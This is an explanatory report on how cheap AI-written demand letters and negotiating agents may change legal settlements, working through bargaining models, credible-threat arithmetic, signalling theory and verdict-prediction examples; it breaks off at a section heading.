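# How AI agents that send demands and threats at almost no cost change legal disputes

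## How the prospect of a court judgment shapes a settlement

A legal dispute usually begins with a demand. A tenant asks a landlord to return a deposit, a collection agency asks a borrower for an overdue balance, or an injured driver asks an insurer to pay for the damage. The claimant makes the demand, and the recipient receives it. If the recipient refuses, the claimant can give up, keep bargaining, or seek adjudication, a binding decision by a court, tribunal, arbitrator or platform. Few disputes reach trial. Most end in a settlement, an agreement in which the recipient usually pays something and the claimant drops the claim.

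Lawyers used to charge for writing many of the threatening letters in this process. AI systems now write such letters, along with the replies and counteroffers, for almost nothing. Whether that changes how much people settle for depends on what determines the amount.

Trials are rare. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken* lists 407,379 federal civil cases that ended in the year to September 2025, of which 1,681, or 0.4%, ended during or after a trial. In 1990 the share was 4.3%. Not all the other cases settled, because some were dismissed by a judge or lost by default when the defendant never responded. Many accounts nevertheless put the settlement rate as high as 95%. Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker (2024), in *Settlement as Construct*, trained machine-learning models on 11 million entries from dockets, the courts' running logs of cases, and found that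 the parties resolved about 57% of federal civil cases, in full or in part. Neither the trial figures nor the 57% estimate includes disputes that ended before anyone filed a lawsuit, which is the stage when demand letters are sent.

The usual explanation of how courts affect cases they never decide goes back to an article on divorce, *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Mnookin and Kornhauser, 1979). Probably fewer than 10% of divorces involved a contest in court, and the average court hearing for an uncontested divorce in Connecticut took four minutes. Mnookin and Kornhauser therefore argued that the main function of divorce law was to provide a framework in which couples could make their own arrangements. Couples "bargain in the shadow of the law" because what a court would order if the talks failed gives each spouse bargaining chips.

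Mnookin and Kornhauser imagined a simple rule under which mothers always get custody and fathers always get two weekends a month. Neither parent would accept a deal that left them worse off than the rule would, but a father who wanted more time with the children could offer money for it, and a mother who wanted less could accept. The rule would limit every bargain without a judge ever applying it. The other factors they listed were the spouses' preferences, the uncertainty of the court's decision and each spouse's attitude toward risk, the cost of the process and who can bear it, and strategic behavior.

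### The basic model

Economists had begun to express a similar idea mathematically in the early 1970s. In their model, p is the claimant's chance of winning in court and J is the amount the court would then award, so the expected judgment is pJ. Cp is the claimant's cost of taking the case to judgment, and Cd is the recipient's cost of defending it. The model assumes the American rule, under which each side pays its own costs whether it wins or loses.

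A claimant who goes to court can expect to end up with pJ minus Cp. A recipient who goes to court can expect to lose pJ plus Cd. So the claimant prefers any settlement above pJ − Cp, and the recipient prefers any settlement below pJ + Cd. The payments in between are the settlement range. Its width is

(pJ + Cd) − (pJ − Cp) = Cp + Cd.

A strong claim moves the whole range of possible settlements up and a weak claim moves it down, but the strength of the claim doesn't change the width of the range, which is exactly the money the two sides would otherwise spend on litigation.

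Daughety and Reinganum (2012), in *Settlement*, work through a case with damages of 100, an even chance of winning, and trial costs of 10 on each side. The expected judgment is 50, so after costs the claimant expects to net 40 from a trial and the recipient expects to lose 60. Both do at least as well by settling for any amount in that range. If the claimant can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, the claimant asks for 60 and gets it. If the recipient can make the single offer instead, the payment is 40. Whoever makes the final proposal keeps the full 20 in trial costs that the settlement saves.

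Real bargaining rarely gives one side that much control, so a common assumption is that the two sides divide the saving equally. Gans (2024), in *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations*, uses this version. If the settlement is t, the claimant gains t − (pJ − Cp) compared with going to court, and the recipient gains (pJ + Cd) − t. Setting the two gains equal and solving for t gives

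t = pJ + (Cd − Cp)/2.

If going to court would cost both parties the same, they settle at the expected judgment, which is 50 in the case above. Otherwise, the party with higher costs does worse. A claimant whose costs are $2,000 higher than the recipient's settles for $1,000 less than the expected judgment, however strong the claim is.

This reasoning holds only if the threat to sue is credible, because the recipient pays to avoid a lawsuit. A threat is credible if the sender would still want to sue if the recipient refused to pay, which in this model means pJ is greater than Cp. Daughety and Reinganum note that most of the literature assumes this, and Gans does too. The assumption is probably reasonable for large commercial cases, but often not for the disputes in which people are now sending AI-written letters.

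### Two claims that are not worth suing over

Take a dispute over $10,000, in which it would cost the claimant $5,000 to get to judgment and the recipient $3,000 to defend. Consider two versions of it. The strong claim has a 40% chance of winning and the weak claim has a 5% chance. ("Strong" is relative: at 40%, the claimant is still more likely to lose than to win.)

| | Strong claim | Weak claim |
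|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning, p | 40% | 5% |
| Expected judgment, pJ | $4,000 | $500 |
| What the claimant expects from suing, pJ − Cp | −$1,000 | −$4,500 |
| What the recipient expects to lose if sued, pJ + Cd | $7,000 | $3,500 |
| Is the threat to sue credible? | No | No |

Neither claimant would sue, so the equal-split formula doesn't apply. It would give $3,000 for the strong claim and minus $500 for the weak one, which would have the claimant paying the recipient. If the claimant would drop the case once talks broke down, the settlement is zero (Anderlini, Felli and Immordino, 2019, *Costly Pretrial Agreements*).

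With these costs, a $10,000 claim needs better than even odds before a recipient has to take it seriously, so a person with a 40% chance of winning gets nothing from a well-informed recipient, just like a person with a 5% chance. The strong claim becomes credible once the cost of suing, Cp, drops below $4,000, and the weak claim only once it drops below $500. Much of the argument about cheap legal AI is about where between those two figures Cp will fall.

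A claimant deciding whether to sue compares the expected judgment only with the costs still to come. If the claimant with the strong claim has already spent $2,000 of the $5,000, only $3,000 remains, which is less than the expected judgment of $4,000, so the threat becomes credible. The rule on who pays legal costs also matters, but it doesn't change the decision in this case. Under the English rule, where the loser pays both sides' costs, the strong claim would be worth $4,000 minus a 60% chance of an $8,000 bill, or −$800, so it would still not be worth suing.

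The zero also depends on the recipient knowing all these figures, and many recipients don't. A firm that receives a demand letter may not be able to tell whether the claim has a 5% or a 40% chance of winning, or guess whether the sender will sue. But it knows that a lawsuit would cost $3,000 to defend even if it won. This gives weak claims a nuisance value, which is the amount the sender can get because paying is cheaper than defending.

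### Five costs that AI may not change equally

The basic model includes only two costs, both of which arise in court. It treats sending and reading a letter as free. Daughety and Reinganum acknowledge that models of settlement generally ignore the cost of negotiating. This did little harm as long as lawyers' fees for trial far exceeded every other cost.

Anderlini and colleagues show that when negotiating costs money, a case can go to trial even though both sides know all the numbers and a trial wastes money. In their example the expected judgment is 100, a trial costs each side 20, and each side must spend 10 preparing before talks can start. With equal bargaining power the two sides settle at 100. If the claimant is a poor bargainer and captures only a tenth of the 40 saved by avoiding a trial, the settlement drops to 84. After spending 10 on preparation, the claimant would have 74, which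 is less than the 80 a trial would bring, so the claimant skips the talks and goes to court. If preparing cost the claimant nothing, the case would settle, because 84 is more than 80, even though a trial would cost the same as before.

To follow the effect of AI, it helps to keep five costs apart.

The claimant bears the cost of sending a demand, and AI has cut this cost more than any other. A letter that once took a lawyer an hour or more now takes a few prompts.

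A reply is now as easy to draft as a demand, but the recipient still has to do the harder work of finding out what happened before deciding whether to pay. In *When AI-Generated Letters, Complaints, and Claims Become Litigation Pressure*, Mohamed and Curran (2026) describe recipients reading longer documents and checking citations to cases that do not exist. They advise firms not to judge how serious a claim is by the letter's length or polish, which means firms have to investigate each claim on its merits. Both authors defend businesses for a living and have no figures for how much the extra work costs, but the mechanism is plausible.

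Carrying out the threat costs the claimant Cp. AI can draft the complaint and motions, which may remove much of this cost for people who represent themselves. The claimant still has to gather evidence, meet deadlines, pay filing fees and appear in court.

Defending costs the recipient Cd. AI can lower this cost, since the recipient's lawyers can use it too, but it can also raise it. Mohamed and Curran report that a claimant with AI files more within each case, and every filing needs a response.

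The last cost is paying for the time that courts, arbitrators and platforms spend judging each case they receive. In public courts, taxpayers cover most of this cost. Neither side pays all of it, so neither fully considers it when deciding whether to settle.

The effect of AI depends on which of these costs falls. If AI cuts only the cost of sending demands, pJ − Cp stays the same, and the claimant with the strong claim still would not sue. If it cuts Cp, some empty threats become credible. If it cuts both Cp and Cd, the settlement range shrinks, because settling saves the parties less money.

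### Why bargaining sometimes fails anyway

Some disputes reach court even though, in the basic model, a credible threat always leads to a settlement because there is always a range of payments both sides would accept. There are three standard reasons. The first is private information, meaning that each side knows things the other cannot check, such as how good its evidence is, and has a motive to exaggerate them. The second is over-optimism, where the claimant's estimate of its chance of winning is so much higher than the recipient's that the difference, multiplied by J, exceeds Cp + Cd. The third is commitment, where one side cannot be relied on to keep to a deal, or has taken a step that makes it unable, or visibly unwilling, to back down.

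The same puzzle comes up in international relations. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) uses private information and commitment problems to explain why rational states fight when some peaceful bargain would leave both better off. Theorists are less comfortable with over-optimism as an explanation. Daughety and Reinganum object that two rational people who learn of each other's estimates should revise them, although they also cite laboratory experiments in which people's estimates leaned in their own favor.

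The over-optimism condition implies that cheaper litigation makes ordinary disagreement in small disputes more likely to end in court. In the $10,000 example, the combined costs are $8,000, so a deal is impossible only if the claimant's estimate of p exceeds the recipient's by more than 80 percentage points. If AI cut the combined costs to $2,000, a gap of more than 20 points would be enough.

### What negotiating agents do today

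In this report, a negotiating agent is an AI system that writes, sends or answers demands and offers for a person or firm. Most agents in use in 2026 draft messages for a human to send, and a few act with less supervision.

Demand letters are the most familiar use of AI in legal disputes. Hoffman's *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?* describes a New York tenant whose landlord raised her rent from $1,389 to $1,395, days after she had complained about two years of broken laundry machines. She had ChatGPT write a letter that cited the rent-stabilization code and called the increase retaliation, and she prompted it "to add more legalese." The landlord fixed the machines. Hoffman thinks the letter worked partly because the tenant could really have complained to the state housing regulator, which makes this another example of bargaining in the shadow of the law.

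The law firm ZwillGen describes a self-represented litigant in California who has sent a wave of demand letters under the state's privacy law and has also filed arbitrations and lawsuits. It notes that even a weak demand can change the recipient's calculations when the sender can follow it with AI-assisted litigation. EvenUp, which sells AI to claimants' lawyers, advertises a 30% increase in settlement values. Burge and Smith, writing in the insurance trade magazine *Carrier Management* in May 2026, believe the true figure is about half that. They have no obvious reason to understate it, since they want insurers to adopt AI for the defense, but neither they nor EvenUp offer a controlled comparison.

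Insurers already use AI too. Allstate's 23,000 claims agents send about 50,000 messages a day, and according to Hoffman, AI now writes nearly all of them while the agents check them for accuracy. In health insurance, companies sell patients AI-written appeals against denied claims for $40 or $50, and some doctors use ChatGPT to make their appeals deliberately long so that the insurer has to spend time on them. The number of appeals could grow considerably. According to figures Hoffman cites for 2023, fewer than 1% of people with denied in-network claims under Affordable Care Act plans appealed, and most of those who did won.

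PYMNTS's *What Happens When a Borrower Tells AI ‘Still Too Much’?* (2026) reports that lenders also use AI to handle borrowers who ask for more time or smaller payments, and that staff take over when the borrower still cannot afford the terms. On the consumer side, Grok Bot phones businesses and negotiates bills for paying subscribers, who remain legally responsible for the calls, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026). So one machine can already make a demand and another refuse it.

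### Five views of what follows

There are five main views of where this leads, and each puts the weight on a different part of the model.

Some people expect threats to lose their force when they cost almost nothing to send, because a lawyerly letter will no longer show that the sender is serious. Recipients will wait for something harder to fake, such as a filed complaint. Others argue that if AI also lowers Cp, the plaintiff's cost of suing, people with valid claims who used to get nothing will have a credible threat for the first time, and firms will settle with them. Still others fear that senders will target recipients who cannot afford to respond, and that these recipients will pay meritless claims or ignore the letter and lose by default.

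The fourth view is that both sides will use the new tools to send more letters, file more motions and produce more evidence to read. Total spending will be no lower than before, and cases will wait in a queue at the courthouse. The fifth view is that the other side responds to commitments rather than messages. A commitment could be money the claimant has already paid to a lawyer, or an instruction that an agent's owner cannot withdraw. On this view, AI matters only if it makes such commitments easier to make and to prove.

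These views can all be right about different disputes, since a tenant facing an insurer is in a different position from a collection agency facing a thousand borrowers. They differ on a few factual questions. Does AI reduce only the cost of threatening to sue, or the cost of suing too? Can recipients tell, at low cost, a claim with a 40% chance of winning from one with a 5% chance? How many recipients answer at all? What happens to cases when courts have more than they can handle? And can a person or firm use an agent to make a commitment that the other side will believe?

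## The view that free threats stop being believed

A lawyer's letter used to frighten people partly because it cost money. Hoffman calls the "well-drafted nasty lawyer's letter" the first tool that generations of lawyers used when they wanted to end a dispute. A landlord who received one could infer that the tenant cared enough to pay for it and might pay for a lawsuit too. When a chatbot writes the same letter in a minute, the landlord can infer very little. The first of the five views starts from this loss of information.

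### Costly signals and cheap talk

The idea that an expense can be informative comes from the economist Michael Spence, who applied it to hiring in 1973. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, and every applicant claims to be able. They can use a degree to tell able applicants from weaker ones, even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as it is harder for weaker students to get. Suppose a degree adds $100,000 to lifetime pay, and costs an able student $60,000 in fees and effort and a weaker one $120,000. Only the able student will get one, so employers are right to pay more for it. Economists call such a degree a costly signal. If the cost fell to zero for both students, both would get the degree and employers would learn nothing.

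A lawyer charges about the same for a demand letter whether the client means to sue or is bluffing. A client who means to sue needs a lawyer to review the case anyway, so part of the fee covers work that will be useful later. A bluffer gets nothing for the fee unless the recipient pays. The fee therefore deterred more bluffers than serious claimants, although it also deterred people with good claims and no money.

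A free letter is closer to cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked. Cheap talk can still be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) describe a firm deciding whether to give a worker, Sally, a demanding job or an easy one. If Sally prefers whichever job suits her ability, she has no reason to lie about it, and the firm can believe her. If she wants the demanding job regardless of her ability because it pays better, she will claim high ability, and the firm learns nothing from the claim.

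*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the cases in between, where the sender wants to exaggerate a little. Some honest communication is still possible, but only in rough terms. Sally might credibly say that she is in the upper or lower part of the range, but not exactly where, and the more she wants to exaggerate, the less precise her message has to be.

Demands for money mostly resemble the case in which Sally wants the better-paid job regardless. Claimants who will sue and claimants who won't both want the recipient to expect a lawsuit, so they send the same letter. Requests for something that only a person with a real problem would want are different. The New York tenant who wrote to her landlord with ChatGPT ended up with working laundry machines, and a tenant whose machines already worked would have had no reason to ask for them. So the view is strongest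 for cash demands.

### A recipient with 1,000 letters

The strong claim from the previous section has a 40% chance of winning $10,000. If the cost of suing drops from $5,000 to $2,000, the threat to sue becomes credible. The claimant will accept $2,000, which is what a lawsuit would bring on average after costs. A recipient who refuses can still expect to lose $7,000.

The recipient cannot tell serious claimants from bluffers, who will drop the matter if refused. Paying costs $2,000 per letter, while refusing costs $7,000 if the sender is serious and nothing if the sender is bluffing. Paying is therefore cheaper on average when more than about 29% of senders (2,000/7,000) are serious.

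Suppose there are 100 serious claimants and 900 potential bluffers. When a letter required a lawyer, only 50 of the bluffers could find one willing to write it at a price they would pay.

| | Letters need a lawyer | Letters are free |
|---|---|---|
| Serious claimants who write | 100 | 100 |
| Bluffers who write | 50 | 900 |
| Share of senders who are serious | 67% | 10% |
| Cost of paying everyone | $300,000 | $2,000,000 |
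| Cost of refusing everyone | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| What the recipient does | Pays everyone | Refuses everyone |

When letters are free to send, the 100 serious claimants have to sue, because a letter no longer proves that they are willing to go to court. Their claims are as good as before, and they are just as willing to sue.

This is a simple version of a model that Katz (1990), in *The effect of frivolous lawsuits on the settlement of litigation*, developed and that Miceli and Stone (2013), in *“Piggyback” Lawsuits and Deterrence*, restate. Their model concerns the cost of filing a suit, but the same algebra works for the cost of sending a letter, k. If letters are cheap but not quite free, the recipient can't settle on one policy. If it paid everyone, all 900 bluffers would write and paying would become a mistake. If it paid nobody, no bluffer would bother, and the remaining letters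 would all be worth paying. The balance comes when 250 bluffers write, which puts the serious share at exactly 2/7, and the recipient pays just often enough for a bluffer to break even. That fraction is

k / (pJ − Cp) = k / $2,000.

When a letter costs $200, the recipient pays 10% of senders, and when it costs $20, the recipient pays 1%. So in this model, cheaper letters lead to fewer payments rather than ever more bluffing, and when letters are free the recipient pays nobody.

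The recipient loses the most. A serious claimant expects $2,000 after costs either way, although a lawsuit takes longer and carries a 60% chance of losing. The recipient's bill rises from $300,000 to $700,000 because it now pays for 100 lawsuits. Miceli and Stone point out that this may have a benefit, since a firm that expects each valid claim to cost it $7,000 instead of $2,000 has more reason to avoid harming people.

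The result depends on how many bluffers there are, because the recipient would still pay everyone if fewer than 250 wrote. The evidence on their number is mixed. The law firm Dentons interviewed in-house lawyers at Irish and international companies, and virtually all of them raised the growing volume of complaints and other correspondence, according to Legal Futures' *Growth in AI-generated legal correspondence “not about to level off”* (2026). David Kirton, a Dentons partner who worked on the research, worries that exaggerated AI-written arguments will drown out genuine ones. Dentons also sells companies a service for handling high-volume complaints, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. But Rose (2026), in *LeO*, reports that research by England's Legal Ombudsman, which hears complaints about lawyers, found that AI is more likely to steer unhappy clients away from complaining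 than toward it. When a chatbot tells people their claim is hopeless, some bluffers never write.

### What firms may look at instead

Hoffman's argument starts from the same loss of information. A good lawyer's letter used to mean that the sender would probably escalate and had the resources to keep going. Once AI makes the letter free, he expects firms to ignore its quality and look for things that people cannot easily fake, such as a complaint filed with the regulator, a hired lawyer, an appearance in person at small claims court, or supporting documents.

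People have already begun adding small costs of this kind. In *Plausible Sentence Generators*, Doctorow (2023) describes having a chatbot write a legal letter to an airline over $439.85. The chatbot advised sending it by FedEx, because paid delivery "send[s] a signal, too." The signal is weak, since someone who is bluffing can also afford a courier.

In Hoffman's view, the main consequence is that an ordinary consumer's bargaining position will depend on whether she can reach the institutions that would act on her threat. If a housing regulator receives more well-drafted complaints than it can handle, threatening to complain will give her little leverage, however good the letter.

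Nobody has measured this shift in legal disputes, but two groups of economists have measured it in hiring. On Freelancer.com, workers bid for short jobs with a price and a written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that before language models spread, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted who would complete the job. After language models spread, employers valued tailoring far less, and it no longer predicted completion. In a simulation without this signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

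Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site, which gave some workers a one-click proposal writer in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring a proposal and getting a callback fell by 52%. It also fell for proposals written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell them apart from the others. Experienced employers changed their behavior the most. The correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores, which come from past jobs, rose by 22%.

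This is very close to what Hoffman predicts. The important difference is that the employers wanted to hire somebody, and Cui and colleagues found no change in how many people they hired overall. A firm that receives demands would be happy to pay nobody, so it could respond to the loss of information by refusing everyone.

The best-documented campaign of bulk legal threats predates chatbots, and it suggests that recipients are good at ignoring them. According to *In the Matter of MPHJ Technology Investments, LLC*, a 2014 complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a patent company wrote to about 16,465 small businesses claiming that their office scanners infringed its patents. It wanted $1,000 or $1,200 per employee, which for these firms meant at least $20,000. It had sold only two licenses by the time it had contacted 8,443 businesses. About 4,870 firms later received a law firm's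 letter with a draft lawsuit attached, and the company sued none of those that stayed silent. Ignoring the letters was therefore the right decision. The high price and doubts about the patents may explain the refusals just as well as the bulk mailing does. The FTC's proposed settlement banned false threats to sue, with penalties of up to $16,000 per letter for future violations. A penalty of that size makes bluffing expensive again for senders the agency can find.

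### When a free letter still works

The view is weakest where a letter contains something the recipient can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that economists treat checkable claims separately from cheap talk because the sender can withhold such information but cannot lie about it. A driver who attaches a dated repair invoice and the other driver's written apology gives the insurer two things it can verify. If everyone with a good invoice sends it, the insurer can reasonably assume that a claimant who sends none doesn't have one.

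Evidence shows that a claim is good, but the recipient also wants to know whether the claimant will sue. If suing over $10,000 still cost $5,000, better documents would make a lawsuit worthwhile only if they raised the chance of winning above 50%. A person with excellent evidence of a $300 loss may still get no reply if suing would cost more than that.

Reputation is another exception, because a law firm that has sued every time a recipient refused can still frighten people with a free letter. Most consumers have one dispute with a company in their lives, so they have no such record. Recipients have reputations too. Mohamed and Curran warn companies that paying weak claims just to avoid the cost of responding encourages repeat and copycat filings, often by the same person.

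The most serious objection is that the recipient can use AI as well. In the example, refusing everyone costs $700,000, while paying only the serious claimants would cost $200,000, so perfect sorting would save the recipient money if it cost less than $500 a letter. Imperfect sorting could also save money. Suppose software picks out 90 of the 100 serious claimants and wrongly picks 180 of the 900 bluffers. A third of the chosen group is serious, so paying all 270 costs less than refusing them. The payments come to $540,000, and the 10 serious claimants the software missed cost another $70,000. The total is $90,000 less than the cost of refusing everyone.

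Software can do this only if it looks at the right things, and writing style isn't one of them. Cohen-Sasson (2026) found in *The New Pro Se* that courts dismissed complaints with signs of AI drafting more often than others (61.1% against 53.6%), even though those complaints cited more law. A bank or an insurer can compare a letter with its own records, probably for far less than $500 if a model does it, but a small landlord who has lost the paperwork can't. Mohamed and Curran advise companies to treat invented citations and near-identical letters as reasons to look more closely, not as grounds for rejecting a claim.

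Sorting may also help the wrong people, because a firm saves money by identifying the claimants who will persist, and they are not always the ones with valid claims. Hoffman cites the law professor Jennifer Oliva, who fears that health insurers will use claims histories to identify patients who won't appeal. A recipient with good enough data could predict from a sender's past whether they will persist, as it once did from the letter, and refuse valid claims from people who usually give up.

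### Stricter procedures and vaguer terms

Hoffman expects firms to change their contracts as well. A language model is good at attacking explicit rules. Given a clear exclusion and a sympathetic story, he writes, it will produce three reasons why the exclusion doesn't apply. Terms such as "reasonable wear and tear" or "sudden and accidental" are harder for it to attack, because the argument depends on facts that the consumer, and so the consumer's AI, may not have. He therefore predicts that contracts will give firms vaguer grounds for refusing a claim.

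He thinks procedural terms will instead become stricter, with shorter notice periods, more required documents and compulsory appraisals. Firms could then reject claims over a missed step without arguing about who was right. Alan Heimlich, an insurance lawyer whom Hoffman quotes, already expects more early dismissals on procedural grounds because AI-written claims contain little about procedure.

Strict procedures would also work as a new costly signal, since only a determined claimant keeps every receipt and meets every deadline. But Hoffman believes that help with procedure is probably the largest concrete benefit consumers will get from AI. If he is right, firms will be tightening requirements that AI is getting better at meeting. He also doubts that all these terms would survive in court, because judges sometimes excuse a missed deadline when enforcing it would be unfair. A consumer usually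 needs a lawyer to win that argument, though. Vague terms are also risky for firms, because courts often read an ambiguous clause against the company that wrote it.

### What the view predicts

If free threats stop being believed, recipients should pay a smaller share of the demands they receive, and more claimants should file formal complaints. In the example, the number of lawsuits rises from 0 to 100. Payments are a better measure than replies, because a firm that has automated its letters, as Allstate has, can reply to every demand without paying any of them. Copyright owners have sent automated takedown notices in bulk for years, so responses to those notices offer an early test.

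If the view is right, settlements should fall before filing and rise soon afterward, once the claimant has shown that the threat was real. A rise in filings alone would not confirm it, since filings would also rise if AI made suing cheaper. Hoffman himself is skeptical that filing rates will change overall. The newly filed cases should also be fairly strong, because they would come from people who used to settle. Cohen-Sasson's dismissal rates are evidence against this, at least for complaints that show signs of AI drafting.

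Those dismissals raise the further problem that a filed complaint may lose its value as a signal, just as the letter did. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions where officials or other credible sources linked a surge in requests to AI. Justice and legal services were the largest group. Governments can respond quickly with fees, rate limits or a requirement to appear in person. A fee or a required appearance would make a filing harder to fake, but it would also exclude claimants who cannot pay or take a day off work.

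## The view that cheap demands help people with valid claims settle

A recipient learns little from a demand letter that costs nothing to send, because the sender may be unable to pay for a lawsuit. If AI also makes suing cheap, the recipient faces less uncertainty, since a claimant who would profit from suing probably will. Optimists about legal AI therefore care more about the cost of suing than the cost of writing letters. They also expect AI to improve predictions of court decisions, which should remove some of the disagreements that now lead to trials. Their case depends on both changes, because cheaper lawsuits without better information can make settlement harder.

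### When suing costs $200

Suppose AI cuts the cost of suing over the strong claim, Cp, from $5,000 to $200. With a 40% chance of winning $10,000, the claimant can now expect to net $3,800 from a lawsuit, so the threat to sue is credible. How much the claimant gets depends on whether the recipient's cost of defending, Cd, also falls.

| | Strong claim (expected judgment $4,000) | Weak claim (expected judgment $500) |
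|---|---|---|
| Suing costs $5,000, defending $3,000 | No credible threat | No credible threat |
| Suing costs $200, defending $3,000 | $3,800 to $7,000, midpoint $5,400 | $300 to $3,500, midpoint $1,900 |
| Suing costs $200, defending $200 | $3,800 to $4,200, midpoint $4,000 | $300 to $700, midpoint $500 |

The last row is the outcome the optimists hope for, because each claim settles close to its expected judgment. In the middle row, the strong claim settles for $1,400 more than it is worth and the weak claim for almost four times its worth, because the recipient is still paying to avoid a $3,000 defense.

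Abramowicz (2025), in *Law's Cost Disease*, expects cheaper legal services to help both sides. More people could afford to enforce their rights, and defendants with strong cases would be less willing to pay nuisance settlements. In Thompson's model in *AI and the law* (2024), however, frivolous claims become more common if filing gets cheaper faster than defending does, and rarer if defending gets cheaper faster.

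A total cost of $200 is realistic only for someone who goes to small claims court without a lawyer. According to figures in Arbel (2025), *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, US lawyers charge an average of $292 an hour, common disputes cost between $2,754 and $6,370, and the filing fee in federal civil cases exceeds $400. But optimists may not want the cost to fall as far as $200, because only the strong claim is credible when the total cost is between $500 and $4,000.

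### Claims that people never make

Arbel thinks AI will also matter before anyone considers suing. He cites an estimate that Americans leave about 120 million legal problems unresolved every year. One of his examples is a housekeeper in Queens whose employers promised her $600 a week and paid her $300. People would usually say she was "stiffed," which doesn't suggest that she had a legal claim for breach of contract.

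Sociologists divide the path to a legal claim into naming, blaming and claiming, which mean recognizing an injury, holding somebody responsible for it and demanding a remedy. When Arbel told ChatGPT that a landlord wanted him to pay for removing mold from the basement, it replied that this was typically the landlord's responsibility. A lawyer would find the answer obvious, but a tenant might not have known there was anything to dispute. Arbel admits that the example is anecdotal.

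High costs also protect people from claims they would rather not face. Arbel notes that firms that buy old consumer debts tend not to sue for less than $500, and often not for less than $1,000. Many of those debts are valid, so the argument for cheap lawsuits applies to these firms too.

Courts can already make small claims credible by letting claimants combine them. If two people with the strong claim share a single $5,000 lawsuit, each pays $2,500 and both threats are credible. But the recipient can divide the claimants, as Daughety and Reinganum (2014) describe in *Settlement and Trial*. It pays one of them to settle, and the other, now facing the full $5,000, gives up. This tactic doesn't work against a claimant who can sue alone for $200.

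### Why cheap lawsuits need better information

The standard account of how private information causes trials is Bebchuk's *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information* (1984). In the version that Daughety and Reinganum explain, the recipient knows how likely it is to lose and the claimant doesn't. An employer, for example, knows what its own time records contain. The claimant makes a single demand. A recipient with a bad case pays because a trial would cost it more, while one with a good case refuses and goes to court. The claimant must choose between a low demand that every recipient would accept and a higher one that some would refuse.

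Suppose the claimant knows only that the chance of winning $10,000 is somewhere between 20% and 60%, with every value in between equally likely. If a trial costs each side $1,500, the claimant's best demand is $4,500. Recipients who have at least a 30% chance of losing will pay it, and the other quarter will go to trial. A demand of $3,500 would settle every case, but the claimant does slightly better on average by demanding $4,500.

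If a trial costs each side only $200, the best demand rises to $5,800, and 90% of recipients refuse it. The claimant has little reason to offer a discount when finding out the truth in court is so cheap. With these assumptions, the share of cases that go to trial is

1 − (Cp + Cd) / (J × the width of the claimant's uncertainty).

The width here is 0.4 (60% minus 20%). When the two sides' costs add up to $400, every case settles only if the width is 0.04 or less. If a better forecast let the claimant narrow the chance to between 38% and 42%, the best demand would be $4,000, and every recipient would pay it.

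Thompson reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that the parties are over-optimistic, rather than that they have private information. With combined costs of $400 in the $10,000 dispute, over-optimism is enough to prevent a deal if the claimant's estimate of the chance of winning is more than four percentage points higher than the other side's.

Abramowicz simulated disputes in which each side has imperfect information about the strength of the case. In his baseline, 6.2% of cases went to court, and halving the cost of litigation multiplied that share by 2.3. Under other assumptions, the multiplier ranged from 1.0 to 3.4. He also suggests that rising legal costs may help explain why trials became so rare, though he says nobody can establish the cause from the available data. If he is right, lower legal costs could bring some trials back. He expects AI to save lawyers less time in the courtroom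 than in research and drafting, which would limit how much the cost of a trial falls.

### A forecast that nobody has to buy

Gans asks what would happen if a company sold a perfect prediction of the verdict. In his basic model, both sides know the same facts and agree on the odds. A buyer can show the prediction to the other side, which can verify that it is genuine.

When suing costs $200 and defending costs $3,000, the strong claim settles for $5,400 without a prediction. If the recipient buys a prediction and it is that the claimant will lose, the recipient discloses it and the claimant drops the case. If the prediction is that the claimant will win, the recipient would prefer to keep it private, but the claimant can infer it from the recipient's silence, because a recipient with a favorable prediction would have disclosed it. The claimant can then settle for $11,400, which is the full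 $10,000 plus half the difference between the two sides' costs.

On average the recipient pays 40% of $11,400, or $4,560, which is $840 less than before. It saves this money because it no longer pays to settle cases it would win in order to avoid the cost of defending them. The recipient would therefore pay up to $840 for the prediction, while the claimant would prefer that nobody bought it.

But both sides can do better by settling before anyone buys the prediction. Suppose it costs $500. Both know that the recipient will buy it if the talks fail. That would cost the recipient $5,060 on average, including the price, and bring the claimant $4,560. If they settle at $4,810 instead, each is $250 better off. The option to buy the prediction lowers the settlement by $590 even though nobody buys it. In the same way, the weak claim's settlement falls from $1,900 to $820, so a good forecast removes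 much of the claim's nuisance value just by being available. Gans concludes that a company selling predictions would have to charge for subscriptions rather than for each case.

The result changes when the two sides disagree about the odds. Suppose the claimant believes the chance of winning is 60% and the recipient believes it is 20%. They can't settle, because they are $4,000 apart on the expected judgment and their combined costs are only $3,200. Each side expects the prediction to prove it right, so the recipient would pay up to $2,720 for it and the claimant up to $1,040. They can't avoid the purchase by settling early, because they disagree about what the prediction will be, so they settle after one of them buys it.

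If the loser pays both sides' legal costs, disagreement about the verdict is a bigger obstacle to settlement, because the costs depend on the verdict too. Thompson shows that the parties can then settle only if the difference between their estimates, multiplied by J + Cp + Cd, is no more than Cp + Cd. In the example, that product is $5,280, above the limit of $3,200. The claimant now values the prediction more than the recipient does, at up to $2,240, because knowing in advance that it would lose would save the claimant from paying for both sides. Gans finds that this rule lowers the highest price a seller could charge for the prediction when the parties would otherwise go to trial, and raises it when they would have settled anyway.

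The inference from silence can easily fail in practice. It works in the model because each side can tell whether the other has bought a prediction. Someone who consults a chatbot in private can ask ten times and show only the most favorable answer. The other side has no reason to trust that answer, and can't tell what silence means. A neutral forecaster, such as an AI mediator that both sides agree to use, would avoid this problem.

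### An experiment in Mexico City

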